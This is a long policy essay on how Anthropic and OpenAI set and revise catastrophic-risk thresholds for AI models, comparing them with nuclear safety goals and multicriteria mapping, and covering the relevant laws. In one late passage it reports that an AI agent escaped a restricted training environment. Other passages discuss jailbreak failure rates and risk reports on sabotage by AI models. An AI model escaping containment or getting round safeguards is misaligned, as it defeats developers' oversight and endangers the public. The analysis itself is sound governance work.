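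Who bears the risk can change the cutoff as much as any fact about the model. The developer earns the revenue and its customers get the help, while an epidemic could kill people who have never used the model. Suppose a miss would cause 1,000 units of loss worldwide, but the company would bear only a tenth of that, through lawsuits and lost business. A company that counted only its own losses would use a cutoff of 9% instead of 1%. Anthropic aims for its models' benefits to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", which implies that it counts everyone's losses. It also implies that large gains for some people could outweigh the deaths of others, and its policy sets no limit on that exchange. The factors OpenAI's advisory group considers do not include who gains from a release.

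Anthropic and OpenAI both imply that missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that misuse of their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, and OpenAI has treated several models as High in biology without definitive evidence. But neither company has published how much worse it thinks a miss would be.

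Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer as a margin, but in October 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates of future progress. Staff still have to judge how close to the threshold a model may come before they act, but readers can no longer see what they decided.

Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about what it withholds. It aims to give a brief reason for each redaction, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report. OpenAI may redact or summarise its published results to protect safety or intellectual property, but its framework does not require it to mark what it has left out.

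### Hidden judgments and missing ones

The best evidence that the companies' judgments are hard to see is a December 2025 evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

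Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues looked for a stated probability and severity of harm, but often found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders then have trouble examining it. A stated limit would also make it obvious if the company later weakened its standards.

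For example, OpenAI decided to release Astra, concluding that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, the model failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests. OpenAI may have accepted that figure because other safeguards would catch most of these requests, because few people would try, or because the benefits were large. Someone who trusted every test result could still think 8.5% is too high, and OpenAI has no stated limit to cite in reply.

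The scores have their own weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. Their benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the evaluation. A company could reasonably dispute the weights, but the finding on risk tolerance would be harder to dispute, because anyone can read Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks and see that neither contains a maximum probability of catastrophe.

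A missing number doesn't prove that a company is hiding one. A company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be in development. Companies therefore seem to omit numbers at least partly because they haven't worked out their limits.

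Developers may also have a legal reason to stay vague. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000 would be easier to accuse of breaking its promise than one that promised to keep the risk acceptable.

Both companies have also published judgments they could have kept private. OpenAI published its five criteria and its definition of severe harm. In February 2026, after the evaluation, Anthropic began requiring its risk reports to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and if so why. This change is important because it makes the company defend a value judgment in public. But a company can explain why it accepted one risk without revealing which risks it would refuse. If Anthropic accepted a 0.1%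 chance of catastrophe because a model helps cure diseases, readers of its report still wouldn't know whether it would have accepted 1% for the same cures.

So technical cutoffs hide only some of the value judgments behind them. The companies are fairly open about which harms worry them, and OpenAI is also open about how severe those harms must be. But they don't state how probable a catastrophe must be before they refuse to go ahead, or how they weigh missing a dangerous capability against raising a false alarm. Those judgments decide whether a company releases a model when the evidence is unclear.

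### What nuclear safety goals state

Nuclear regulators have published the kind of number that the AI companies leave out. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for reactors. One is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that an average person living near a plant already faces. The Commission set the same proportion for deaths from cancer. If about five in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, the first goal allows

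*0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005*

or five extra deaths a year for every ten million people exposed. Nobody could derive the 0.1% from physics. The Commission judged that this much extra risk was small enough, and anyone who disagrees knows which number to attack.

Even this number leaves out some values. When the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. An accident like that could meet a goal for prompt deaths and still ruin a region. The Commission also uses its goals to guide regulation and does not require each plant to prove that it meets them.

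An AI company could not simply copy the figure. If 10,000 people live close to a reactor, the goal allows 0.005 expected deaths a year. A model that could help cause a pandemic endangers everyone, and the same limit on individual risk, applied to 340 million Americans, would allow 170 expected deaths a year. A rule that is very strict for a reactor might seem far too lax for a model, although each person's risk is the same. Someone would have to decide whether to limit the risk to each person, the total number of deaths, or the chance of an enormous disaster.

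AI companies also have weaker evidence that they could meet such a limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) as something to aim for. The company says it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This difficulty is a good reason not to claim that a model meets a numerical goal, but a much weaker reason not to have one, since a company can state the most risk it would accept before it can measure the risk precisely. The Commission's own estimates of accident risk were very uncertain in 1986.

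### The case for a plain cutoff

A company that publishes the values behind a threshold still needs the threshold. If it instead estimated *p*, *C* and *M* for each new model and decided from those, it could easily change the answer. Suppose *p* is 5%, *C* is 10 and *M* is 1,000, so the company must treat the model as dangerous. A week before the launch, a manager argues that a delay would really cost 60. The cutoff rises from about 1% to 60 ÷ 1,060, or about 5.7%, and the company can go ahead. The manager might be right, but nobody should trust a calculation that a company revises when it is about to lose money.

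A fixed cutoff reduces this temptation because the company chooses it before knowing which product it will delay. People can see that Astra passed OpenAI's cutoff on the virology test without agreeing on the value of a life, and an outside tester with access to the questions and the model could repeat the test. The company still makes value judgments, but it makes them once and in advance. This is a strong defence of plain cutoffs, especially where the same people assess a model and advise on its release.

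Even an informal commitment is easier to check if it is in writing. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the old thresholds, contrary to the expectation it had published.

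This defence doesn't cover a threshold that depends on words such as "significantly" or "meaningful", because a company can decide what they mean after seeing the results. It only partly covers OpenAI's test scores. OpenAI sets the cutoffs in advance, but its advisory group makes the finding by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a score above the cutoff does not determine the finding.

That discretion is reasonable because a fixed test can be wrong. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because they might miss emerging risks or be too strict. A company could keep much of the benefit of both approaches by letting staff add precautions but not waive them. A score above the cutoff would trigger the precautions automatically, and staff could still require them for a model that scored below it. This would cause more false alarms, which is acceptable if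 a miss would be a hundred times worse than a false alarm.

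## Bringing more people and criteria into the judgment

A company that fixes a cutoff in advance still has to decide whose view of the risks and benefits it should reflect. At Anthropic and OpenAI, it mostly reflects the views of a few senior staff. They may understand the models better than anyone else, but they have no special knowledge of how a nurse, a vaccine researcher or a farmer would weigh a small chance of an epidemic against having a useful tool.

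### Advice that keeps its disagreements

Stirling thinks experts' advice on uncertain evidence should be plural and conditional. They should give decision-makers several reasonable interpretations instead of one, and tie each to the assumptions and values behind it. An advisory group that worked this way might report that a model was below a threshold if attackers could get no more out of it than the testers did, but above the threshold if they could get twice as much, and that two of the group's seven members expected attackers to manage that.

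Stirling concluded from his experience of setting standards for toxic substances that expert advice would often be more accurate if it recorded disagreements and the reasons for them. Committees spend hours negotiating one interpretation, and recording the disagreement might take less time. He also thinks a single definitive finding is the most open to political manipulation, which is plausible because someone who wants a particular decision then has only one conclusion to influence.

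The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee already publishes its members' contrasting recommendations on interest rates and explains why they differ, but it still sets a single rate.

Experts can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Stirling lists several that regulators might ask, including "is this tolerable?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" A capability threshold is meant to answer the first, while a company that argues from marginal risk is answering the second. The same model could do well on one question and badly on the other, and a committee that had to agree on a single sentence might never notice that its members were talking about different things.

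Stirling's evidence that plural advice works in practice is thin. He took part in the UK's 2003 scientific review of genetically modified (GM) crops, which reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views. He recalls that supporters and critics worked together better because neither side had to lose, but this is one participant's impression. The review's minutes also recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and by 2010 nobody had repeated the experiment.

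### Multicriteria mapping

Stirling and his colleagues developed multicriteria mapping in the late 1990s to produce this kind of advice. A project starts with a question that people on every side can accept as fair. For AI, the question could be how society should get the benefits of models with extensive knowledge of biology without making an epidemic more likely. Asking only where to put the threshold would exclude people who think nobody should release such models.

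Next, typically in an interview of two to three hours, the researchers present a few core options, which every participant has to appraise so that the researchers can compare the results. In *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025) suggest no more than about six core options for participants who are not specialists. Participants can add their own options. In an AI project, the core options might include a low threshold, a high threshold, access for vetted laboratories only, and filters on every model regardless of its test results.

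Participants then choose their own criteria. Coburn and colleagues advise researchers not to supply a list, because it could steer people's answers. Three or four criteria are enough to begin with, and about twelve is the practical limit. A participant can also declare a principle, which rules an option out however well it does otherwise. Many economists consider such absolute judgments irrational. Coburn and colleagues reply that ordering options this way is as consistent as trading off their merits, just as a dictionary consistently puts every word that begins with A before every word that begins with B, whatever letters follow.

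Next, the participant gives each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion, and the interviewer notes the assumptions behind each score. For example, a high threshold might score badly on protection if attackers learn to get around the company's safeguards, and well if they don't.

The participant then gives each criterion a weight, which should reflect how much the difference between the best and worst options on that criterion matters. This is easy to misunderstand. Someone who values lives far above convenience could reasonably give convenience the larger weight if the options differed enormously in convenience but hardly at all in lives saved.

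Finally, the software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

*total = Σ weight × score*

It does this once with the pessimistic scores and once with the optimistic ones, so every option gets a range. Participants who think the result misrepresents them can change anything. The researchers compare the ranges from different people but do not look for one best option, and they treat the recorded reasons as at least as important as the numbers.

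### Two thresholds and two sets of weights

In this invented example, two people compare a low threshold, which triggers safeguards early, with a high one. They agree on every score out of 100 for protection against catastrophe and for legitimate users' access to the model. But one puts 70% of the weight on protection, and the other puts 70% on access. (The example leaves out a step in which the software rescales the scores.)

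| | Protection | Access | Total with weights 70/30 | Total with weights 30/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 70–90 | 20–40 | 55–75 | 35–55 |
| High threshold | 30–70 | 70–90 | 42–76 | 58–84 |

The low threshold's pessimistic total with weights of 70/30, for example, is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55.

For the person who cares more about access, the high threshold always scores higher, because its worst total (58) is above the low threshold's best (55). For the person who cares more about protection, the low threshold scores 13 points higher if things go badly, and the high threshold scores one point higher if they go well.

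The scores also show how far the weights would have to move to change the result. If *w* is the weight on protection, the high threshold's worst total is 70 − 40*w* and the low threshold's best total is 40 + 50*w*. The high threshold therefore wins throughout whenever

*70 − 40w > 40 + 50w, which means w < 1/3*

No weights make the low threshold win throughout, because the high threshold might turn out to protect people just as well.

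A company could use such a map to decide what to investigate. If new tests of the safeguards narrowed the high threshold's protection score from 30–70 to 30–40, its total with weights of 70/30 would be 42–55, and the low threshold would do at least as well in every case. If the tests instead narrowed the score to 60–70, the total would be 63–76, and the high threshold would be ahead in both the pessimistic and the optimistic case. So the tests could determine the choice for the person who cares more about protection, but not for the other person, who would choose the high threshold either way.

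### Oilseed rape, kidneys and the climate

*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) used the method to compare ways of growing oilseed rape with and without genetic modification. The food company Unilever paid for the work, and Sue Mayer directed GeneWatch UK, a group that monitors genetic technology. According to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, the researchers interviewed twelve leading figures from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, research institutes and environmental organisations.

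Scientific advisory committees usually emphasise what their members agree on. But the study found that members differed radically on which issues to include, how to describe them and which mattered most. European regulators at the time left out many issues that concerned the public and did not compare GM crops with a proper range of alternatives.

Civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. When he presented them to the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, she welcomed seeing the different perspectives set out for each option. This suggests that officials can underestimate what ministers are able to use, though it doesn't show that the mapping led to a better policy.

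A later dispute over GM crops shows how much depends on which options are compared. In British field trials published in 2003, GM oilseed rape and beet were worse for wildlife than conventional varieties, while GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the trials should have compared the GM crops with conventionally bred varieties that also tolerate weedkiller. *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, first published in 2004, argues that this was a legitimate debate but not a purely scientific one, and that whether a technology is safe enough depends partly on how it compares with its alternatives. AI companies face the same choice when they decide whether to compare a model with the tools of 2021 or with their rivals' latest products.

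Consulting twelve experts is not the same as consulting the public, however. Wakeford, who studies public participation, values multicriteria mapping because it widens the range of expertise and exposes experts' assumptions, but does not regard it as a method of citizen participation in itself.

Deliberative mapping brings citizens into the appraisal alongside specialists. Gail Davies and a team at University College London used it to study how Britain should address its shortage of kidneys for transplant. They recruited four panels in the London borough of Camden, each with twelve men and women who had no prior knowledge of the subject. The STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* reports that each panel met six times and appraised the options with multicriteria mapping. Specialists made their own appraisals in separate interviews and met the citizens at a joint workshop. Despite wide uncertainty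 and disagreement, some policies came out clearly ahead of others.

The panels provided judgments from people who had spent weeks on the question and had heard from specialists who disagreed, but forty-eight people from one borough cannot show what percentage of the country supports a policy.

A 2012 study at the University of East Anglia compared proposals for engineering the climate with other ways of dealing with climate change. Its specialists and citizens' panels consistently rated measures such as renewable energy above the engineering proposals, whereas narrower assessments had reached very different results. An AI company that compared only a high threshold with a low one could similarly overlook vetted access, even if it would work better than either.

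### Outsiders at the AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both consult people from outside, mainly to check how the company has applied its thresholds.

| | Who chooses them | What they see | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (internal) | OpenAI | Test results and safeguards | Whether a model has reached a threshold, and whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI's outside experts | OpenAI | Not specified in its framework | Risks, safeguards or a planned release, if OpenAI asks |
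| Anthropic's external reviewers | Anthropic, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The risk report, with only legally necessary redactions | The report's evidence, reasoning and public redactions |

OpenAI writes in its legal framework only that it "may" seek input from outside experts and other stakeholders. In practice, outsiders have sometimes done more than check the company's work. For example, the 14 surveyed experts helped it set score cutoffs for Astra, although the company had already written the threshold that those cutoffs were supposed to represent.

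Anthropic's rules for reviewers are much more detailed. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Anthropic also excludes teams whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with AI companies. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must not disclose confidential information but may criticise the report and the company's conduct.

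The timing limits the reviewers' influence, because the board may finish with a report before they comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews completed first and may later require this. Even then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would not have to follow the reviewers' advice.

Reviewers may dispute any key claim in a risk report, including a claim that the benefits justify the risks, so they can challenge some of Anthropic's value judgments. But Anthropic chooses reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. That experience helps them recognise a misleading test, as METR's staff did when they reviewed the company's evidence on automated research, but it gives them no special authority on how many deaths a product's benefits would justify.

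Amodei has proposed that companies also bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has begun working with such evaluators. They could find problems that are missing from a risk report because the staff who write it don't know about them. For example, an embedded evaluator might have noticed that Anthropic's biology filters were not running on its contractors' platforms. But people who work beside a team for months may come to share its assumptions.

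These arrangements all bring in more people who can judge evidence, but none is designed to find out how the people who would bear the risk weigh it against the benefits.

### What surveys can add

Surveys reach far more people than panels do, but they have to ask simpler questions. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Eighty per cent said it should, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

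These answers suggest that most Americans would put more weight on protection than on speed, but they don't show what threshold people would choose. It's unclear whether a model that failed all 300 attempts at a dangerous task counts as "proven safe", since its true success rate could still be 1%. People might accept that as proof if waiting meant losing a cancer drug, but not if it meant losing a better chatbot. In the invented example, even someone who put 70% of the weight on protection would need to judge how well the safeguards would work before choosing between the two thresholds. The surveys also covered only Americans, while an epidemic could kill people anywhere.

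A panel could learn more by showing people several thresholds, with the likely number of blocked users and the range of estimated deaths for each, and asking what would change their minds.

### Delay, secrecy and tactics

The kidney project took a year and a half, while OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra's cyber abilities in less than four weeks. No company could run a project like that for every model, but it could run one when it writes a threshold and consult the results when a model comes close. OpenAI's biology thresholds date from April 2025 and still applied to Astra in September 2026, so there was time for a faster process. Twelve three-hour interviews take only 36 hours, and a company could repeat them every year as new options appear. A full set of citizens' panels is harder to justify, because a process as slow as the one in Camden might finish just as the company replaced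 the threshold.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Participants need to know what the models can do to score how well a threshold protects people, and some of those details could help an attacker. A company could have specialists with permission to see the details give the scores for protection. Citizens could still choose the weights, because they can decide how much a lower chance of an epidemic matters to them without seeing those details.

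The drawback of this division is that the specialists' own values would enter the result through their scores. Coburn and colleagues point out that a score also reflects how much a person values a difference, just as an extra pound means less to a millionaire than to someone with a hundred pounds. A joint workshop like the one in Camden would let citizens question the specialists about this, but citizens would still have to trust the specialists about evidence they could not see themselves.

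Participants may also answer tactically. An executive who wants a high threshold could give the low one a score of 0 for access. If nine other people gave it 60, the average would fall from 60 to 54 and readers wouldn't see why. On a map, they would see nine scores of 60 and one of 0, along with the executive's explanation. The interviewer also asks people to explain extreme scores and apparent contradictions. People therefore gain less by exaggerating than they would in a vote or an average.

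Anonymity weakens this protection. Researchers normally publish a general label such as "industry executive" instead of a name, which helps participants speak freely but makes it harder for readers to judge what they have to gain. The choice of participants matters even more. If a company invited ten of its customers and two public health officials, their answers could be honest and still overstate how widely people supported a high threshold. An oversight panel with members from different sides, which the manual suggests for projects that bear on policy, would make such a skewed selection harder.

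The most common complaint is that a decision-maker needs an answer and a map doesn't provide one. Stirling replies that Nobel-winning work on rational choice shows there may be no single answer to find. A small example makes the point. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three ways of handling a new model:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business users | Release with filters | Vetted users only | Hold |
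| Biosecurity specialists | Vetted users only | Hold | Release with filters |
| Critics of privileged access | Hold | Release with filters | Vetted users only |

Two of the three groups prefer filters to vetted access, two prefer vetted access to holding, and two prefer holding to filters. Whichever option the company chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. If the groups voted on two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever set the order of the votes could decide the outcome, and a single verdict would conceal that.

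Often the answers are less divided, as the kidney and climate studies found. But when they are divided, a company could cite whichever participant supports the decision it already wanted to make. Stirling concedes that plural advice can be manipulated, and argues only that it makes the pressure easier to see. For that to work, the company has to publish the scores and weights behind its choice. If it chose the high threshold in the earlier example, it would have to admit either that it put most of the weight on access or that it expected its safeguards to work well. If it relied on the safeguards and they later failed, everyone could see that its reason for the decision no longer held.

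## Changing a threshold, and who has the authority to do it

A company that never revised its thresholds would keep enforcing its early mistakes. A trial might show that an ability it feared gives novices little help, or an attack might show that a model below the threshold can do serious damage. But a threshold costs the company money whenever it delays a product, so the company also has a motive to change it, whatever the evidence. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

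### Telling evidence from commercial pressure

Outsiders can check four facts about a threshold revision, even though they cannot know the company's motives. The first is whether the company announced beforehand what would justify the change. If a company had promised to raise its biology threshold on finding an uplift below one percentage point in a trial of 1,000 novices, nobody could accuse it of inventing that reason later. The second is whether the change makes the rule stricter or looser, since a company seldom gains commercially by making its own rules stricter. The third is how close the company's models are to the threshold, since loosening it looks worst when a model is about to reach it. The fourth is whether somebody who earns nothing from the model had to approve the change, since such a change deserves more trust.

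A revision can do badly on these tests and still be right. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy so that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger further testing instead of stronger protections. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had set the original threshold before it understood the threat well, and later decided that those protections weren't needed for such abilities. The change made the policy looser, but companies should correct a guess when they learn more.

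A company can also leave a threshold alone and weaken the safeguards it triggers. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its stronger security standard had to stop. It activated that standard for Claude Opus 4 later that month. Anthropic argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people getting around the model's filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no model was about to need the standard.

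### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not build them in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise with a list of what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights moved to the industry list. Anthropic kept the protections already in place and added risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

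Anthropic had given some warning that it might do this, in escape clauses that GovAI traces through earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points to this history in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but grants that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Anthropic did not invoke either clause, however. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

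The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The earlier policy had two thresholds for AI research, and a model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain how it had made the risk of misalignment acceptable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but that it was getting harder to be sure. Fourteen days later it dropped the threshold and kept only the higher one, which required a model to compress two years of progress into one. However, Anthropic had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, so that less would depend on that uncertain judgment.

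The direction and timing of the change both look bad. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. That is a claim about competitors, and it does not rest on new evidence about the danger. Anthropic did not argue that a pause had become unnecessary to keep its models safe.

GovAI still viewed the change fairly favourably. Its reviewers had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an open admission to a promise that the company would break. They also accepted that the old policy discouraged honesty, because a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if it must then pay for enormously expensive security. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions, and that the new policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release. Anthropic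 must have a strong argument for safety in certain cases, but the company itself judges whether the argument is strong enough to qualify.

The two reviews propose similar remedies. GovAI suggests requiring board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. For any substantial increase in capability, Mowshowitz would require approval from the board, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Either rule would have placed little burden on Anthropic, which could have adopted one without promising to pause.

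### New wording for AI research and novel weapons

Anthropic changed the remaining AI research threshold twice more within five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the comparison with 2018–2024 and instead required progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI. In July, Anthropic added that, to meet the threshold, progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace the company had seen before AI contributed much.

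The July addition can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 60% of its old record pace without AI tools, and that the tools raise it to 120%. AI has doubled the pace, which could have met the threshold in April. It does not meet the threshold under the July wording, because progress is only 20% faster than the old record. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress which AI merely keeps steady may never accelerate.

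That is a good reason, but the change made the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's August risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, when METR considered it plausible that they had crossed even the new threshold. The best evidence that Anthropic was not trying to escape the threshold is that in November it declared the harder version met, based on its forecasts. By then, though, a declaration had much less effect on the company than it would have had under the old policy, because it no longer implied a pause. This supports GovAI's point about honesty, but it also shows that the threshold now restrains the company much less.

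The novel-weapons threshold moved in both directions at once in May 2026:

| | Until May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much the model helps | It "significantly" helps, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | It replaces a scarce specialist, so that a well-resourced team can do the whole job |
| How bad the weapon is | Potentially "far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

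A model that doubled a team's chance of making an extraordinarily deadly pathogen, without replacing the specialist, might have met the old threshold but not the new one. A model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet only the new one. In the changelog, Anthropic explains only that the new wording tracks the threat more closely. It could have made the change easier to judge by listing which of its existing models, if any, met only one of the two thresholds.

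### OpenAI's rewrites

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also made its policy clearer in some ways and looser in others. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels with specific duties: High, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones. But OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, so its models were probably already close to that level when it revised the framework.

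The rewrite that OpenAI promised in August 2026 is late by the company's own timetable, because Astra reached the Critical level under the old wording. A simple way to check the new text is to ask whether Astra would still count as Critical. If it would not, OpenAI should be able to point to something it has learned about the danger since September.

| Revision | Did the company announce the conditions beforehand? | Direction | Was a model close? |
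|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rewrite, April 2025 | Only in general terms | Mixed | Probably, in biology |
| Anthropic's rewrite, February 2026 | Partly, in clauses it did not invoke | Mostly looser | Yes, in AI research |
| Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, May 2026 | Only in general terms | Mixed | The policy does not specify |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, July 2026 | Only in general terms | Looser | Yes |
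| OpenAI's rewrite, promised in August 2026 | Yes, but it missed its deadline | Depends on the new wording | Yes, Astra |

No outside body had to approve any of these changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The officer also interprets the policy, so the company can change what a threshold means in practice without revising the text.

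### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic now makes different promises depending on what its competitors do. The promises to delay apply only to models that cross its AI research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
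| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weaker safeguards | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's table omits the situation in the last row. Mowshowitz noticed the omission and considers that situation the most likely. Amodei has since written that American companies at the frontier "are rarely more than a few months apart", which supports this view. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to delay.

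Companies defend such clauses by arguing that if one of them paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. The company that paused would lose influence, as well as the money and advanced models it needs for safety research, and others would build the dangerous models anyway. This could well be true of a pause lasting years.

Critics answer that every developer can reason the same way. Suppose three companies have filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases a similar model whose filters stop only half. Attackers can use the fourth model, so each of the other companies can truthfully argue that weakening its own filters would add little risk. If all three do so, the least careful company has set the standard for everyone. The fourth company might repair its filters, but each of the other three could still cite the remaining two to excuse its own weak filters.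 OpenAI's clause is better because it requires the company to remain more protective than the rival it cites. If every company followed that rule, the one with the weakest filters would have no worse rival to cite and would have to strengthen them.

Recent events also weaken the companies' case, at least for short delays. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. No clause about competitors required either delay. Both companies were still leading the field at the end of November, though these delays do not show that a company could survive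 a year-long pause.

If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on an argument from marginal risk, its risk report must describe what it knows about its competitors, how the comparison with them affected its assessment, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

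The rules for changing the policy are weaker than the rules for crossing one of its thresholds. The Trust can refuse to approve a report that justifies crossing a threshold by pointing to competitors, but the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the threshold itself. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of any risk report. Letting it also veto looser thresholds would close the gap between the two sets of rules.

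### What the law requires

The laws now in force or about to take effect mostly hold companies to thresholds that the companies write themselves.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to regulating the threshold itself. It sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, but signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, explain why they consider a given level acceptable, and leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. They may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable by their own criteria, and when they change their framework, they must record how and why. A regulator could therefore object to a missing or badly argued margin, but would have no official figure to compare the margin with.

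California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law defines how severe a catastrophe must be to count, much as OpenAI's legal document does, but it lets each company choose its capability thresholds and sets no acceptable probability of catastrophe. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would expose a change made without a reason, but a company may still loosen a threshold just before a model reaches it, as long as it explains why.

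New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. This act too requires companies to publish their thresholds but does not specify what those thresholds should be.

Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not itself set binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let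 the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These bills would give the disputed judgment to a public official, who would have the same limited evidence but would not profit from the release.

### The November 2026 proposals

On 30 November, both companies' leaders called for limits that would apply to everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the two main principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one.

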